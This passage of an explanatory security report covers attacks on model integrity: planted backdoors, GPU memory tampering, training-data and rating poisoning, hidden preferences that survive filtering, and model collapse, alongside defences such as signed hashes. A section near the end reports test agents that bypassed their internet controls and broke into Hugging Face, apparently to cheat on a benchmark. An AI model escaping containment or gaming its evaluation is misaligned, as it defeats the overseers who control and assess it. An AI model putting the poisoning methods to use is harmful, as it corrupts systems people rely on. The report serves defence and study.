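| CLP | Prunes suspicious parts of the network | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy on the customer's task fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Tries to separate out and unlearn the backdoor | Left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.94% |

Yang and colleagues count CLP as a failure because the repaired model lost accuracy, but a clean ResNet18 adapted in the same way scores only 54.10% on this task. The poisoned model did better before the repair because the attacker had trained it on similar images, and CLP seems to have removed most of that advantage along with the backdoor. A customer who had never seen the inflated score might find the repaired model about as useful as a clean one.

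Yang and colleagues say the defences failed because the backdoor was dormant. That explanation fits the three removal methods, which were applied to the model before adaptation. It fits the three detectors less well, because they were run on the adapted model, where the trigger alone is enough to activate the backdoor.

An ordinary accuracy test can also reveal the attack. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet, the large photograph collection it was originally trained on, fell from 76.15% to about 72%. With 50,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so anyone who knows the original score would clearly see the drop, although Yang and colleagues describe performance as well preserved. A customer who tested the model only on his own task would instead see accuracy rise from 51.58% to 91.04%.

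The attacker must know roughly what the customer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The customer must also match old classes to new ones the way the supplier recommends. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. Because the customer never changes the weights, the experiment doesn't show whether such a backdoor would survive the support assistant's weekly retraining.

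### Changing the weights in memory

A server copies the weights into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. An attacker who can change that memory can alter the model without changing the file.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, altered a trained model's weights in GPU memory using Rowhammer, an attack that researchers had used on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Accessing one row of memory cells thousands of times in a few milliseconds makes charge leak from nearby rows until a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The attacker shares a GPU with the victim and has only ordinary user rights. The attack also requires that the victim's memory software reuse freed space predictably and that error-correcting code (ECC) be switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory repair a single flipped bit.

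The researchers searched four memory banks on an Nvidia A6000 for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A single flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing among 1,000 classes. The 16-bit weights they attacked have a five-bit exponent, and changing its top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips they tried on models hit this bit. The other two hit less important bits and never changed accuracy by more than 0.08 points.

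These results come from the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, though eight attempts were enough, on average, to cause a near-total collapse that anyone using the model would notice. A backdoor would require flipping particular bits chosen in advance, and an attacker with eight usable bits has few to choose from. Lin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who planted backdoors by flipping bits, but their own experiment showed only sabotage.

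Nvidia recommends ECC as the main defence, though turning it on caused a measured slowdown of 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory. That advice now looks weaker because *GPUThor* (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks and concluded that ECC does not make GPUs secure. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two other teams that used flips in GPU memory to take full control of the host machine's main memory. Their attacks work only when the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, is off, which is the usual factory setting.

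In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated a more precise kind of tampering, in which an attacker writes to memory directly and so doesn't depend on which bits happen to flip. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute.

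The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either the data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data centre) or the baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing a server remotely). The operator must also have disabled certain security settings. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and change the server's memory, including the weights.

These conditions make the attack harder, but they are plausible. Eclypsium says attackers could get in through several flaws in baseboard management controllers that a researcher disclosed in summer 2026. Nvidia supplied the platform and, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration. A spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees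 that protections exist but says they work only if operators configure them properly.

Two hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One called the attacks fundamentally the same as any other that writes directly to memory, which supports Nvidia's point about novelty. The demonstration shows that a known way of writing to memory can produce a plausible wrong answer instead of a crash. CNN's report gives no success rate, number of altered weights or score on ordinary questions, so nobody can compare the attack with BadEngram on those measures. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of hardware.

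### Are direct edits a lesser threat?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main route for attacks on integrity. They give direct changes to the weights lower priority because they expect such changes to be fairly easy to detect. Their examples are random noise, which raises the model's error, and pruning, which leaves visible zeros in the weights.

GPUHammer's damage fits this reasoning, since a model that scores below chance is easy to spot. BadBone fits in part, because a comparison with the original would show its four-point fall on ImageNet. The other edits don't fit, because they left no such signs. PoisonGPT and BadEngram changed specific weights for a specific purpose, and neither produced a block of zeros or a clear fall in the ordinary tests their makers ran. ProjectDiscovery's model made no errors on its ordinary prompts. A developer who compared only these scores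 with the earlier ones would have passed all three models.

Banerjee and Aarne could reply that they were writing about the most advanced developers, who keep their own checkpoints and can compare the weights directly. Subtracting the original Qwen weights from the BadEngram version would leave zeros everywhere except in the small set of weights that Fogel and colleagues retrained. This defence is sound, but it depends on the developer having a trusted copy, and it would work equally well if the edit had no effect on the error.

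They do worry about model swaps, and they again recommend trusted references as the defence, in the form of checksums and signed checkpoints. An attacker inside the company who saved a ProjectDiscovery-style edit over the original file would be carrying out a swap. Once an edit is well targeted, the distinction therefore matters little in practice, and such edits should rank with swaps.

The experiments don't settle whether direct edits are a bigger threat than poisoned data. In each file attack, the researchers could already change the weights, and they measured what they could do with that access, not how hard it would be to get. Poisoning a public dataset requires no access to the developer's systems, which is a large part of why Banerjee and Aarne put it first. Unlike the developers they had in mind, the support company lets its whole machine-learning team write to the folder that holds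 the weights, so a targeted edit may be the easier attack there.

### What a trusted hash would have caught

Fogel and colleagues wrote and tested a program that checks every file in a model against a manifest signed by the publisher before loading the model. The program accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the BadEngram version. Checking only the large memory table would have missed the attack, because every entry in the table was unchanged.

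For the other attacks, the result depends on whose hash the user trusts.

| Attack | Reference the user needs | Would the check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | EleutherAI's own hash | Yes, but a hash from the lookalike repository would match |
| ProjectDiscovery | Alibaba's hash of the original Qwen model | Yes, if the user expected the original |
| BadEngram | The publisher's signed manifest | Yes |
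| BadBone | The hash of the model before the supplier altered it | Yes, but the supplier's own hash would match |
| GPUHammer and Eclypsium | Any hash of the stored file | No |

Hash checks are harder to apply in the ProjectDiscovery case because many people download modified models on purpose, including "abliterated" ones, edited so that they no longer refuse requests. These files are supposed to differ from the original, so a mismatch with Alibaba's hash doesn't show whether they contain a backdoor. Only a hash from whoever modified the model should match. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk, but a signature from an unknown modifier would also provide little assurance.

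The support company's weekly models are also meant to differ, so each needs its own hash. A protected hash of the new checkpoint would expose a later edit like PoisonGPT's or BadEngram's. Conversion legitimately changes the file's bytes, so the company needs a second hash for the converted file, produced by a conversion job it trusts.

Neither hash detects changes made after the weights are loaded into memory, so the server can verify the correct file at startup and still answer customers with weights altered a minute later. Restarting the server reloads the clean file, which removes the attacker's changes and most of the evidence.

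## Experiments on retraining with unchecked data

To poison training data, an attacker only needs a way to get examples into the pipeline. The route determines how many examples they can add, how much of the content they control, and who might notice.

### Spam filters retrained on incoming mail

Spam filters were an early target because they learn from mail that anyone can send. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, and after the next retraining those words count as evidence of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became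 useless.

A simplified version of the scoring shows why 1% can be enough. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and two of the spam ones. Its spam score is its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and legitimate mail, or about 2%. If the attacker adds 100 spam messages that all contain the word, the score rises to 50%. The score of a rarer word, found in ten legitimate messages and no spam, would rise from 0% to 91%. One message can hold thousands of words, so the same 100 messages can raise the scores of much of the vocabulary.

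Nelson and colleagues also described a narrower attack, in which the messages contain words the attacker expects in one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, so that the victim never sees that email. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* describes the reverse, where attackers get spam labelled as legitimate so that the filter lets it through. Checking the labels would not have exposed the first attack, because every label was correct, and this limitation also applies to language models. The 1% figure does not, because language models keep no separate score for each word.

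### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the publisher made the list. If a site's domain name has lapsed by then, whoever buys it decides what the user receives with the original caption.

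In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year by buying the domains that hosted them. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

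To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. They couldn't change the captions, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time, though this is a rough estimate based on a single trained model and ten target labels. In a second test, the poisoning made an image safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

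Nobody seems to have used the attack before Carlini and colleagues described it. In a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they found only one domain that had changed owners and begun serving different images, and its new owner was a domain dealer showing advertisements. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly, sampling only a few thousand domains, because more than 170 million of its images had changed since its release.

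Their proposed defence is a hash check. The publisher stores the SHA-256 hash of every image next to its address, and the download tool discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the images were sound when the publisher hashed them. But the check also rejects harmless changes, since resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its bytes. The same dataset had 3.3 million images when it was first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would discard 62% of the images still available and keep a third of the original dataset.

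A perceptual hash, which gives similar fingerprints to images that look alike, would keep more of the images. It would also let poisoned images through, because an attacker can craft one whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

After the researchers warned the publishers, the publishers provided SHA-256 hashes for six datasets, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Two older collections of face photographs had hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading those collections did not check them.

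Text from Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying every article in a predictable order. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even after they revert it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from the public edit history that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. That figure leaves out account bans and rate limits, which would stop an attacker well short of it. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

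Holding a Wikipedia snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections made in that time would remove most vandalism, because editors undo about half of all reverted edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A hash of the snapshot wouldn't help, because the poison is already there when Wikipedia computes it. The support company copies its conversations every Sunday, so an attacker could similarly submit his ratings late on Saturday, leaving nobody time to notice them before the copy is made.

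### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how many poisoned documents an attacker must get into the training data to compromise a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. In the main runs, the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

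They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a model's output consists of improbable tokens. An increase of 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably worse. With 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens in total, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
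|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave it no extra protection.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the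 time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They estimated from formulas fitted to these results that a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about three more poisoned examples for Llama and five more for GPT-3.5, but they caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which limits what can be concluded from the experiments. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, explains that researchers can measure gibberish during pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), but can reliably measure a backdoor that produces vulnerable code only after fine-tuning. Gibberish is of little use to an attacker who wants anything beyond sabotage. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain circumstances, would need more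 examples. The result at 13 billion parameters also may not hold for the far larger models that companies now deploy.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

The share of poisoned data matters when clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, so the attackers who pushed the false refund rule had to match the honest customers in number.

A rare trigger phrase has no such competition, because no clean document contains it and so none teaches the model to respond to it normally. Each poisoned document shifts the model's response in the same direction, and training on billions of tokens of unrelated text barely weakens this effect. Hillel and colleagues explain their results with user ratings in much the same way. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

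If this is right, a percentage is a poor safety limit for a growing dataset. A company that allows up to 0.1% bad data would accept ten bad conversations in a set of 10,000, which is probably too few for a backdoor like these. In a set of a million, it would accept 1,000, which is more than enough.

### Ratings from ordinary users

The attacker in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, like the support assistant's customers, couldn't write the model's answers, so he could reward a false statement only after the model produced it. He worded his requests so that the model sometimes gave the false statement and sometimes the true one, and upvoted the false one. The variation matters because training changes little if the model already gives the same answer every time.

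The main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model, and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The model had to choose between two statements about an invented animal. It picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question in his prompts. In similar tests, it chose false financial news 80.7% of the time and insecure code 53% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

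Diluting the poisoned data gave limited protection here as well. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model still wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but invented facts and false news had almost no effect on its written answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned with a new fact.

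The training method also seems to matter. The main results come from a method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When Hillel and colleagues switched to one that learns from pairs of answers, they reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on free answers. They call this comparable with the main results, which is hard to accept because the main results were 51% and 65%.

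The support assistant writes free-form replies, so customers would find it hard to teach it a wholly invented refund rule. They could more easily push it towards something it already does sometimes, such as granting refunds too readily. All the feedback in the experiment was simulated, and a real company may screen votes before training on them, but the attack needs only about a hundred prompts and votes.

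### Ten examples in a fine-tuning run

Contractors, data suppliers and staff can often add examples in which they control both the question and the answer. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that ten such examples can be enough to poison a model. According to Digital Trends, she fine-tuned an open-weight model on them, and it then reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

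Digital Trends doesn't name the model or give the size of the training set. The size matters because ten poisoned examples out of 20 would be far less surprising than ten out of 10,000. Paxton-Fear also ran the training herself, so she could choose the settings. Souly and colleagues found that raising the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 needed from 90 to 20. An outsider who slips examples into the support company's Sunday snapshot can't choose the learning rate.

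Her result, like ProjectDiscovery's $8 backdoor, is therefore best read as showing what a dishonest model supplier could do cheaply, not as evidence that suppliers are doing it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but adds that nobody has a reliable way to detect such poisoning.

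### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

Filters can look for insecure code and odd trigger phrases, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned data without such visible signs. The researchers told one model to favour a particular person, country or religion and had it give short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the favoured subject and trained other models on the rest, but most of those models still picked up the preference.

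GPT-4.1, for example, named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of test questions after training on one such dataset, even though the researchers had first removed a random tenth of the examples. Models trained on clean data almost never did so.

The researchers then gave the defender advantages that no real defender would have. They told a filtering model which subject the data favoured and exactly how they had made the data. The filter flagged 1.4% of the examples that favoured Catholicism and no more than 5.8% of any of the four main datasets. GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered data still named Catholicism 66% of the time. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced this only to 44%. The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples and used it to clean the data for a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. This stopped one of the four attacks.

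Simpler versions of these filters, given no information about the attack, caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a visible trigger word, so the failure here wasn't simply due to bad filters. The hidden preference seems to be spread thinly over wording and emphasis across thousands of answers, so no single answer reveals it. Draganov and colleagues haven't identified which features carry it.

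This effect depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned, and most of the main datasets were entirely poisoned. The share probably matters because no trigger separates the poisoned answers from the clean ones, so training on each clean answer pushes the model toward ordinary writing and weakens the hidden preference.

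That makes the attack impractical for a few customers with accounts. It is better suited to someone who supplies most of a dataset, such as a contractor, or a company whose model other developers use to generate training examples. The strength of the effect was also hard to predict. Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers after training on data that favoured him, but named Catholicism in only 12% after training on data that favoured Catholicism.

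Asking the finished model about its loyalties and favourites worked better than filtering the data. Another model flagged the answers as suspicious in every test of the simple version and in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well on a version that showed the preference only when the user's message touched on a certain subject. The experiments covered preferences and short answers, not dangerous skills, and nobody tested whether human reviewers would notice what the filters missed.

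### Decline without an attacker

Retraining can damage a model even when everyone involved is honest. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text and lost rare material first, an effect the researchers call model collapse.

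Sampling alone can make rare topics disappear when a model is retrained on generated data. Suppose one support conversation in 1,000 concerns a rare fault, and the assistant is as likely to write about each topic as its training data was to contain it. If it generates 1,000 new conversations, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fault. A model trained only on those conversations won't learn about the fault or generate examples of it for later models. Common topics almost never disappear this way, so average accuracy may hardly change.

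Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers don't normally throw their old data away, and compared replacing the training set in each round with adding to it. Replacing the data made the models worse, while adding to it largely prevented the decline.

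The difference is easy to calculate for a model that only estimates an average. Suppose each round draws a new sample of the same size from the previous model, and a single sample adds one unit of squared error. If each sample replaces the last, the expected error after 52 weekly rounds is 52 units. If the company keeps every sample, the newest one makes up 1/n of the data in round n and adds 1/n² units. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression. However, keeping every sample makes the training set grow every week, and after 52 weeks it is 52 times its original size.

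Customers keep asking the support assistant new questions, and their votes add information from outside the model, so it isn't in a closed loop like the one in these experiments. But it learns only from answers it wrote itself, so the range of its answers could still narrow. Including a fixed set of staff-written answers in every round of retraining would be an easy precaution.

### Whether poison lasts from one round to the next

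Because each week's training starts from the previous week's weights, the support company also needs to know how long the effects of poisoned data last. Souly and colleagues continued to train several poisoned models on clean data. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In the Llama experiment, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor.

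Examples that directly contradicted the backdoor weakened it much faster. GPT-3.5 had learned to answer in German after a trigger, and 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. This fits the explanation that the count matters because unrelated text barely affects the response to a trigger, which is also why such text takes a long time to erase the backdoor.

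In the support assistant, then, the false refund rule should fade faster than a backdoor with an odd trigger phrase. Honest customers ask about refunds every week and some will vote down a wrong answer, but none will type the trigger phrase.

Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the language-switching model sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped most of these false activations but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly, so for a while the backdoor was more precise than when the attacker planted it.

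Backdoors may persist longer in larger models. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. This doesn't conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues, who tested persistence in smaller models or with a backdoor added by fine-tuning. But a company shouldn't count on weekly retraining to remove backdoors.

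None of these experiments added fresh poison over many rounds, so we can only infer whether its effect builds up. If nothing faded, an attacker who contributed ten examples a week would reach 250 in 25 weeks without ever submitting a suspicious batch. If each week's clean training erased a tenth of the accumulated effect, the effect would level off at the equivalent of 100 examples. An attack through ratings could also reinforce itself, because once the assistant gives the false answer more often, the attacker has more chances to reward it, until honest customers start voting it down.

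Keeping old training data, the remedy for model collapse, can make poisoning worse. A company that retrains each week on all its past conversations will train on the poison every time, which keeps its effect from fading. Staff answers written before launch don't carry this risk, provided nobody can alter them.

Restoring an old checkpoint may not be enough either. If the company discovers a hidden preference in the assistant, restores clean weights and then retrains on its stored conversations, it will train on answers the compromised model wrote. Draganov and colleagues' results suggest the preference could return this way even if the company searches the text carefully first. They tested training that copies the answers directly, and the effect of training on ratings is unknown. Discarding the answers from the affected weeks would be safer.

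## Incidents and faulty updates in deployed systems

The researchers in these experiments knew what they had changed, but a company whose deployed model misbehaves has to work that out afterwards, often from incomplete records, and then decide how much to publish. The public record therefore mixes real damage with attempts, demonstrations and unconfirmed claims.

| Case | Status |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Confirmed harm |
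| Attacks on Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Attempted attacks, effect unpublished |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Harm to a research project, on the company's own account |
| Hugging Face's file-conversion service, 2024 | Demonstrated weakness |
| Text planted on GitHub and DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Effect on the model unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Confirmed harm without an attacker |
| Anthropic's serving faults, 2025 | Confirmed harm without an attacker |
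| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, 2026 | Real attack, number of victims unknown |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, 2026 | Confirmed breach, no evidence of altered models |

### Tay, Gmail and DeepSeek R1

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within hours, users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. The company apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Because the posts were public, people could notice the problem without a monitoring system.

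The evidence only partly supports describing Tay as an early case of data poisoning, as writers on AI security often do. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat a sentence, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the abuse changed the model's weights, a store of past replies, or nothing that outlasted the conversation. Tay lacked a check on what it took from users and posted under Microsoft's name.

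The attacks on Gmail were more clearly aimed at training data. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

The simplified SpamBayes scoring used earlier shows what the attackers stood to gain. Suppose a word appears in 100 of 5,000 spam messages and in none of 5,000 legitimate ones, so its spam score is 100%. If attackers get 300 more messages containing the word labeled as legitimate, the score falls to about 26%. Gmail's filter is far more complex, and Google didn't publish how much spam got through or how quickly it noticed. The case is good evidence that attackers try to poison a deployed model through user feedback, but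 it doesn't show that they succeeded.

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By their account, he placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The only source they give is a post that Pliny co-wrote.

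The claim needs evidence both that the text reached R1's training data and that it caused the behaviour. Outsiders cannot check the first because DeepSeek hasn't published that data. A prompt that gets past R1's guardrails doesn't show that the text caused the behaviour, because R1 was easy to manipulate anyway. In early 2025, Cisco researchers reported that an automated attack had succeeded on all 50 of the harmful requests they tried.

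A fair test is possible because anyone can download R1. A researcher could run it without web access, so that it couldn't look up the planted text, and compare the planted phrase with similar phrases that nobody had posted. If the planted phrase worked far more often, that would be evidence of poisoning. Running the same prompts on a model that finished training before the text appeared would help rule out the possibility that the wording is just persuasive.

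The cited evidence shows only that the story is plausible. Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, and one determined person could post that many. For now, Semgrep's view that there is no public evidence of such an attack is the better one.

### ByteDance's intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also rejected online claims that the intern had disrupted a cluster of 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

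ByteDance's statement didn't explain how the intern interfered with the training, how long the interference lasted or how the company noticed it. Chinese news outlets relayed anonymous posts claiming that the intern had used a flaw in model-loading software to put destructive code into files that colleagues shared, and that their training results then rose and fell for no apparent reason. If so, ByteDance lacked the same check that the support company lacks on its shared folder. But the posts are anonymous, and ByteDance disputed other parts of the story circulating with them.

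ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage in public. Later that year, Chinese media reported that it was suing the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which gave it a reason to put the damage high. Neither account of the damage comes from an independent investigation. The dismissal and ByteDance's acknowledgement of sabotage establish that an insider disrupted model training at a major developer, but not that he changed what any released model does.

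### A conversion service and a fake repository

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, developed the conversion attack that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Many older model files use a format that can run code when someone opens the file. Hugging Face therefore offers a service that converts them to safetensors, a format that holds only numbers. The service opens the old file on its own server, writes a new one, and proposes the change to the model's owner, who can accept or reject it.

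In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could submit a model file containing hidden code to Hugging Face's conversion service, which would run the code while converting the file. The code could steal the access token that the service's bot used to propose changes to repositories. The attacker could then propose altered weights to other repositories under the bot's name, and an owner who trusted the bot would accept them.

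HiddenLayer demonstrated the weakness but didn't report that anyone had exploited it. Owners couldn't have caught such a proposal by comparing file hashes, because conversion always changes the hash. They could have loaded both files and compared the weights, which should stay the same if only the format changes, but few would do this for a routine proposal from the site's own bot.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Attackers then created a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository's instructions told users to run a script to set up the model. On Windows, the script installed malware that took screenshots and stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other programs. Because users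 ran the script themselves, the attackers didn't need a flaw in Hugging Face.

The repository used a lookalike name, as PoisonGPT did, but the harmful part was a script beside the model, not the weights. The script read its next command from a public web page, as ProjectDiscovery's backdoor did, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the hash of any file in the repository. HiddenLayer reported the repository, and Hugging Face disabled it. Further analysis found six more repositories with a similar script, all under one account and with names based on well-known models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude.

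The fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News notes a suspicion that these figures were inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. Even a genuine download did no harm until the user ran the script on a Windows machine, and the malware also tried to avoid running inside virtual machines. The number of victims could therefore be a small fraction of the download count. The incident still shows that popularity on a model-sharing site is a bad substitute for checking who published a file.

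### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models had reduced safeguards, got around the controls that kept them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat on the test, which drew on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

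Hugging Face published its detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agent first took over a code-testing environment belonging to a customer of another company, then used it as a base to attack the servers that automatically process datasets on Hugging Face.

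The agent got in by two routes. The first used HDF5, a format for numerical data in which a file can refer to data stored elsewhere. The agent's dataset referred to files on Hugging Face's server, and the processing software opened them and returned the contents, including passwords, access tokens and the software's source code. The second used a template, a piece of text with placeholders for the server to fill in. The agent put program code in a placeholder, and the server ran it. The agent then collected more credentials and moved through the internal network towards the company's source code.

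The incident began with a malicious dataset, but it was not data poisoning, because opening the dataset was enough to trigger the attack and no model had to learn from it. A retraining pipeline that accepts files in complicated formats has the same exposure. The support company's conversations are safer because they are plain text, but collecting customers' attachments would introduce this risk. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that dataset-processing pipelines get almost no security scrutiny. He gave no figures, but the two open routes into one of the field's most important sites lend his remark some support.

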